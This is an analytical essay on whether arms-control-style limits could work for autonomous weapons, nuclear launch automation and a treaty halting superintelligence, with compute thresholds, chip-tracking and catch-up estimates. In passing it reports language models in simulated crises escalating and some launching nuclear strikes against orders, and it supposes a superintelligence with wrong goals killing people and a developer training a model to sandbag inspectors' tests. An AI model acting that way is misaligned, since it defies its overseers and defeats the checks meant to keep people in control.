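| Rule | What armies that obey give up | How rivals could check | What an ignoring minority takes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons | Many missile and drone defenses | Wreckage, after use | A great deal, because those who obey lose protection |
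| None that target people | Some firepower against infantry | Wreckage and victims, after use | Protection from the minority itself, but not from others |
| A person reviews every target | Speed, and some attacks under jamming | Hardly at all | More as a war goes on |
| A person decides every nuclear launch | Very little | Hardly at all | Safety from the minority's own errors |

Merkle's second claim is right about a complete ban. A navy that gave up guns like Phalanx would be exposed to missiles from any country that had not joined, and from many that had. But few governments want a complete ban. Since 2021 the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limiting where armies may use the rest, for how long, and against which targets. Such a treaty would still let ships shoot down missiles and soldiers use automatic defenses against drones.

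A ban on weapons that target people also draws the kind of simple line that Scharre and Lamberth recommend, though negotiators would have to decide whether a tank, which has people inside, counts as a machine. The ban would not protect Ukrainian soldiers if Russia ignored it, but people facing armies that obeyed it would still benefit, as they do from a partial ban on mines.

The disadvantage to countries that obey the treaty is harder to judge. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and autonomous weapons would help it attack infantry when jamming cuts its radio links. Its alternatives include drones that trail a long optical fiber, which can't be jammed, but the fiber can snag or break. Even if its enemy had signed, an outnumbered country might reasonably refuse this ban for the same reason that Finland left the landmine treaty.

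A rule requiring a person to review every target could be the first to fail in a long war, even though it sounds more modest. Like the submarine rule, it lets armies keep the weapon but forbids the most convenient way to use it. A jammed drone that must wait for approval will miss its target, and each side will suspect that the other has stopped waiting. An army can also follow the rule formally while barely reviewing its targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked for attack in Gaza. Israel's army disputed the account and said that analysts check targets independently.

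Human control over nuclear launch is the best candidate for agreement, because only nine countries have to comply and none gains much by refusing. At UN discussions in Geneva in 2026, many participants insisted that humans must make launch decisions, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), though the meeting reached no consensus on what to do about military AI in general. The United States, Britain and France committed to human control in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed it in November 2024.

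Experiments provide some evidence of the danger. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All of them tended to escalate, and on rare occasions most chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Both studies used games with invented countries, and no government is known to have proposed letting a chatbot launch missiles, but the results are a good reason not to allow it.

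Suppose, for illustration, that automating a country's nuclear launch decisions adds a 0.1 percent chance of a mistaken launch each year. If all nine nuclear powers automated, the chance of at least one such launch within 50 years would be about 36 percent. If eight followed a rule to keep humans in charge and one ignored it, the chance would be about 5 percent. That is still alarming, since one launch could start a nuclear war, but the eight would have removed most of the added danger.

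Armies that obeyed the treaty would not have disarmed themselves. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to approve any launch. Even if Russia removed those officers, the United States would have little reason to build a similar system, because American submarines could survive a first strike and wait for a human order.

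## Could a ban on more advanced AI survive the computing power it missed?

The nuclear powers would give up very little by keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, but a great deal by halting the development of more capable AI, because many governments expect AI to determine which countries are richest and strongest. Most proposals for a halt aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Opponents reply, much as Merkle did to Joy, that if careful developers stop, rivals or hidden projects will build it first.

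### Who makes the race objection?

In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilization. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that he has also indicated he joined the AI race because he believes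 it would happen without him.

Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, so that democracies have time to be careful. Freitas and Merkle likewise doubted that a ban on nanotechnology could work but still hoped to slow an opponent down.

The objection is strong against a country that stops alone. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimated in late 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The unregulated remainder would then include the whole Chinese AI industry, which is far more than 0.01 percent. If China stopped as well but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. It is harder to say what would happen if both countries stopped and enforced the halt on everyone else.

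### Why the people most afraid of AI want a worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until an AI model performs well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can reliably read the model's goals from those numbers or set those goals directly. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

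Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty warns that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds such a system. This is weakest-link harm. Consistent with Merkle's argument, MIRI concedes in a reply to critics that one reckless project outside the treaty could cancel out the caution of every member, and that under a partial halt the most responsible developers slow down while the reckless race ahead.

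Merkle expected careful laboratories to use their lead to build defenses. Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI think that no laboratory, however careful, knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so letting the careful ones go first protects nobody.

As a rough calculation, suppose a careful developer's superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless developer's has a 30 percent chance. A halt that leaves only reckless developers at work then reduces the risk if they have less than a one-in-three chance of building superintelligence before the halt ends. If the two risks are instead 95 and 99 percent, the halt helps as long as the reckless developers' chance of success is below about 96 percent. Both versions leave out the benefits of AI and any progress on safety during the halt. People who disagree about a halt may therefore agree about the computing power it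 would miss but disagree about how much safer the careful developers are.

Few experts are as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares. Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at 10 to 25 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. At those odds the race objection deserves a serious answer, which depends on how likely it is that someone could build more advanced AI with the computing power the ban missed.

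### What the proposed agreement would ban

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, drafted a full treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that ran it. The treaty would mainly control *compute*, the computing power used to train or run AI models, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. It measures training runs by the number of arithmetic operations and chip clusters by comparison with Nvidia's H100 chip.

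| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors both approve, using listed methods only |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared site open to inspectors |
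| Research toward more capable general AI | Banned, with exceptions for safe, narrow uses |

These limits are strict. By mid-2025, companies had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 at the time, so the rule on clusters would affect few private individuals. A cluster that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

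People could keep using existing AI models, and the treaty allows safety evaluations, medical tools and self-driving cars. This answers part of Merkle's complaint, since researchers could keep studying how to make AI safe. But they could not test their ideas on more advanced models, where some companies think the useful safety research will happen.

The treaty's members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If a country or group moved toward superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disable its hardware. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with holdouts, and wants at least as much adherence as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has. Both examples are awkward when the harm has to happen only once, because North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions, and inspectors lost track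 of Iran's enriched uranium after the bombing of its nuclear sites.

Other proposals would allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four set firm limits on training, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

### How many chips could it miss?

The research group Epoch AI put the world's stock of advanced AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Working from that count, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

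A million chips is about 5 percent of the total, or 500 times Merkle's .01 percent. Most of them may belong to universities and small companies that nobody has listed, and are probably not deliberately hidden. But smugglers have also brought chips into China, probably between 100,000 and a million H100s by late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues.

New chips would be much easier to control than existing ones. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the processors, and three companies make the special memory those processors need. Governments could track each new chip from the factory to a declared site. MIRI adds that chips wear out, so a country cut off from new ones would slowly lose the stock it had.

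Finding chips that people have already bought is harder. The biggest data centers use as much electricity as a small city and need conspicuous cooling equipment, so a government would struggle to hide one from its rivals, but small sites look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as dangerous models come to need less compute, the search for hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail first.

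The share of the world's chips is also a misleading measure, because nobody trains a model on all of them. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). If we treat all chips as equal, 0.01 percent of the world's stock is about 2,000 chips, or 2 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster. The million unaccounted-for chips would make a cluster ten times that size if gathered in one place. A ban that missed a cluster that large would be in trouble from the first day, but scattered chips are much less useful, at least until developers get better at training one model across many sites.

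The 16-chip limit, by contrast, allows an unmonitored group about 0.016 percent as many chips as a 100,000-chip cluster has. Merkle's 0.01 percent is close to what the treaty would deliberately leave unmonitored.

### How long would the remainder need to catch up?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, and that the remainder has a share r of the compute that went into the best model before the halt. After t years the same model needs only 1/gᵗ of the original compute. The remainder can train it once 1/gᵗ has fallen to r, which takes

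t = ln(1/r) ÷ ln(g) years.

If the ban misses 0.01 percent of computing power and efficiency triples every year, the remainder catches up in about 8.4 years. If efficiency stops improving, the remainder never catches up.

For some time, the usual estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, in which it halved every 8.4 months, or fell a little less than threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrived at about threefold, by tracking the falling price of running AI models on standard tests and then removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition.

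Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are mostly higher, but they vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. He warned that his best guess might easily change. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate. But in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found only about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of training data stay the same.

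The table gives the catch-up time in years for each estimate.

| Remainder's compute, as a share of the best model's | g = 1.6 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (10 chips against 100,000) | 19.6 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 2% (2,000 chips) | 8.3 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 10% (10,000 chips) | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

With Ho's best guess for g, the remainder needs four years instead of 8.4, and his range for g gives 2.4 to 13.3 years. The uncertainty about g matters as much as the size of the remainder. A remainder with 2,000 chips and threefold yearly gains takes nearly as long as one with ten chips and tenfold yearly gains.

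These times cover only catching up with the best model from before the halt, and building a superintelligence would take longer. If it takes a thousand times as much compute, a group using the remainder would need another 6.3 years at threefold annual gains, or another 3 years at tenfold. Nobody knows the real factor. The times are too long, however, if the group already has the old model. Anyone can download the leading open models, and a thief who stole a closed one would not have to train it again. The formula also assumes that the group trains for no longer than the original developers did. Running its chips four times as long would save 1.3 years at threefold gains.

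### Would efficiency keep improving under a ban?

All these estimates of g come from years when the whole industry was spending freely on research, and much of that progress would be impossible with only the small amount of computing power a ban missed.

Part of this progress comes from distillation, the common practice of training a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it learned from, with about 3 percent of the training compute. MIRI's sixtyfold figure measures how fast developers catch up with an ability that an earlier model had reached. During a halt, developers using the unregulated remainder could copy the last legal models, but nobody would be making better ones for them to copy. The high estimates of g may therefore be about right for catching up with existing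 models but too high for progress beyond them.

Some improvements also work best on a large scale. Ho describes experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Most of the gains they traced came from two changes whose benefits grew with scale. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a very long way to the size of real models. If the pattern holds, though, a group with few chips would benefit less from such discoveries than the industry did.

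Scher and colleagues do not rely on this and would ban the research itself. If efficiency tripled each year, one chip could do the work of 16 after two and a half years. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. A single discovery can also arrive without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

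The research ban is the part of the plan closest to what Joy wanted, and it has the weaknesses that Reynolds listed. Officials would have to decide which discoveries lead toward superintelligence, even though the same mathematics may improve a medical tool. They would also have to check what people were thinking about. Scher and colleagues suggest interviews and whistleblower protections, and they point out that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments have tracked similar numbers of nuclear weapons scientists, but most of those scientists already worked for governments, and few could have continued their work at home on a laptop.

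The ban doesn't have to stop every discovery to be useful. If it cuts the yearly gain in efficiency from tenfold to twofold, a remainder with 0.01 percent of the compute needs 13 years instead of four. By the same formula, even a perfect search for chips would only postpone the problem if research were unrestricted, because ever smaller stocks of chips would become dangerous.

### When AI does the research

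AI models already help write the software that AI research depends on. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 study of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Codex's contributors completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days, up from about 2 percent a year earlier. If AI takes over most of the research, g will no longer depend on how many human experts the unregulated projects can recruit.

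If AI makes research a constant five times as fast, the formula's catch-up time falls from 8.4 years to 1.7. But each better model might also help find the next improvement sooner. Cutting the compute needed by a factor of 10,000 takes about 13 halvings. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the last, the whole series takes less than five years, however many halvings are added. If each halving instead takes 20 percent more time than the last, because the easy ideas run out, the 13 halvings take about 50 years.

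One of the main disputes in AI forecasting is which of these is closer to the truth. Ho thinks the runaway version is possible but less likely than he once did, because much of the past progress in efficiency seems to have depended on using ever more training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that if new methods pay off mainly in large training runs, an AI improving itself on a fixed set of chips would eventually stall. The paper treats this as an extreme case, and adds that researchers facing a lasting chip shortage might learn to make better use of small runs. In another Epoch AI report, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers.

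All three arguments apply more strongly to a small remainder than to a large company. But Barnett, who is also at MIRI, points out that a model that takes 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few. If somebody had a model that could do AI research by itself, a handful of chips might be enough to make real progress. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people used AI models as well as how they trained them, and Barnett considers monitoring use far harder. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem either, because no government could prove to another that it had destroyed every copy. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

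A halt can therefore tolerate much more unregulated computing power if it begins before such a model exists than if it begins afterward. MIRI's November 2025 draft was meant to take effect before then, so it did not restrict the use of existing models. AI models have improved a great deal since the draft, so a treaty signed now might need to restrict some models people already use.

### How long could two rivals keep a pause?

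Even with no hidden groups, the United States and China would have to worry about each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. It takes some of its numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose "Plan A" has the two countries pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower slows as it catches up because it has less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. The model is a mathematical version of Joy's answer to Merkle, though Gan inferred the 81 percent from the scenario rather than measuring it.

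Gan also estimates the risk of catastrophe, starting from the group's assumption of 75 percent for a single country at full speed. The risk is 80 percent if both countries race, 27 percent if both pause for a year and continue safety research, and 29 percent if only the leader does. By these figures, the responsible party greatly reduces the risk by pausing, even if its rival carries on. But the figures depend on the assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced AI makes both countries safe, perhaps by defending everyone. If each country's program instead stays dangerous until it finishes, the risk after a joint two-year pause is 79 percent, compared with 7 percent under the original assumption.

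Gan then asks when a country would cheat. He values keeping the agreement at 2.5, getting away with a secret advance at 3.2, and an open race, which follows if the other side finds out in time, at 1. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p. That is less than the value of keeping the agreement when p is above 32 percent, so inspectors can deter a government even if they are far from certain to catch it.

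A government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time at that level of inspection. That may be acceptable for a missile treaty, where a successful cheat gains an advantage, but it clearly isn't for people who believe that one success would kill everyone. They need inspections that would stop a violator who can't be deterred, and those cost much more.

The other difficulty is that inspectors have less time to detect cheating the longer a pause lasts. Chip factories keep running during Gan's pause, and total compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheated on the first day would need 12 months to catch up, but one that cheated after two years of compliance would need only 5.7. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, that rises to almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, neither country has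 reason to sign. Plan A needs 60 months. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production, which ought to make the catch-up time shrink considerably more slowly.

### The limits that OpenAI proposed

In November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, one of the companies in the AI race, called for limits on that race. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the industry agree on limits tied to a measure of AI models' capabilities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). On November 30 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, followed with a post titled "People must remain in control of the future."

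Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could rise as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They also warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the goals its makers intended, if it were far beyond human understanding.

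This proposal is much weaker than MIRI's, because it would let AI become smarter than people by stages, while MIRI wants to stop well before that point. But a company that proposes it accepts an important part of MIRI's case, that limits can be worthwhile even if some developers might ignore them. The race objection, taken without qualification, implies that such limits are pointless.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure, on average, as somebody choosing among ten equally likely words, and a lower number means better predictions. Unlike a count of training operations, perplexity reflects improvements in prediction that come from more efficient methods. A limit on perplexity could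 therefore stay the same, while a limit on compute has to fall every year to keep up with such methods.

But perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Companies also train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at programming or planning without making it better at predicting text.

The 1972 freeze on missile launchers had a similar gap. It didn't limit warheads, so both sides put more of them on each missile. Companies held to a fixed perplexity would have the same reason to improve whatever the limit didn't count. Inspectors could partly correct for this by testing what models can do, though a developer might train its model to do badly on the tests.

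An agreement among companies would also leave a large remainder, including every developer that didn't sign and any secret government program. If those developers mostly copy the leaders, as in Gan's model, limits on a few companies would slow nearly everyone for a while. If they can make their own discoveries, they will catch up, and the companies that signed will then face pressure to raise the limits whether or not their safeguards are ready.
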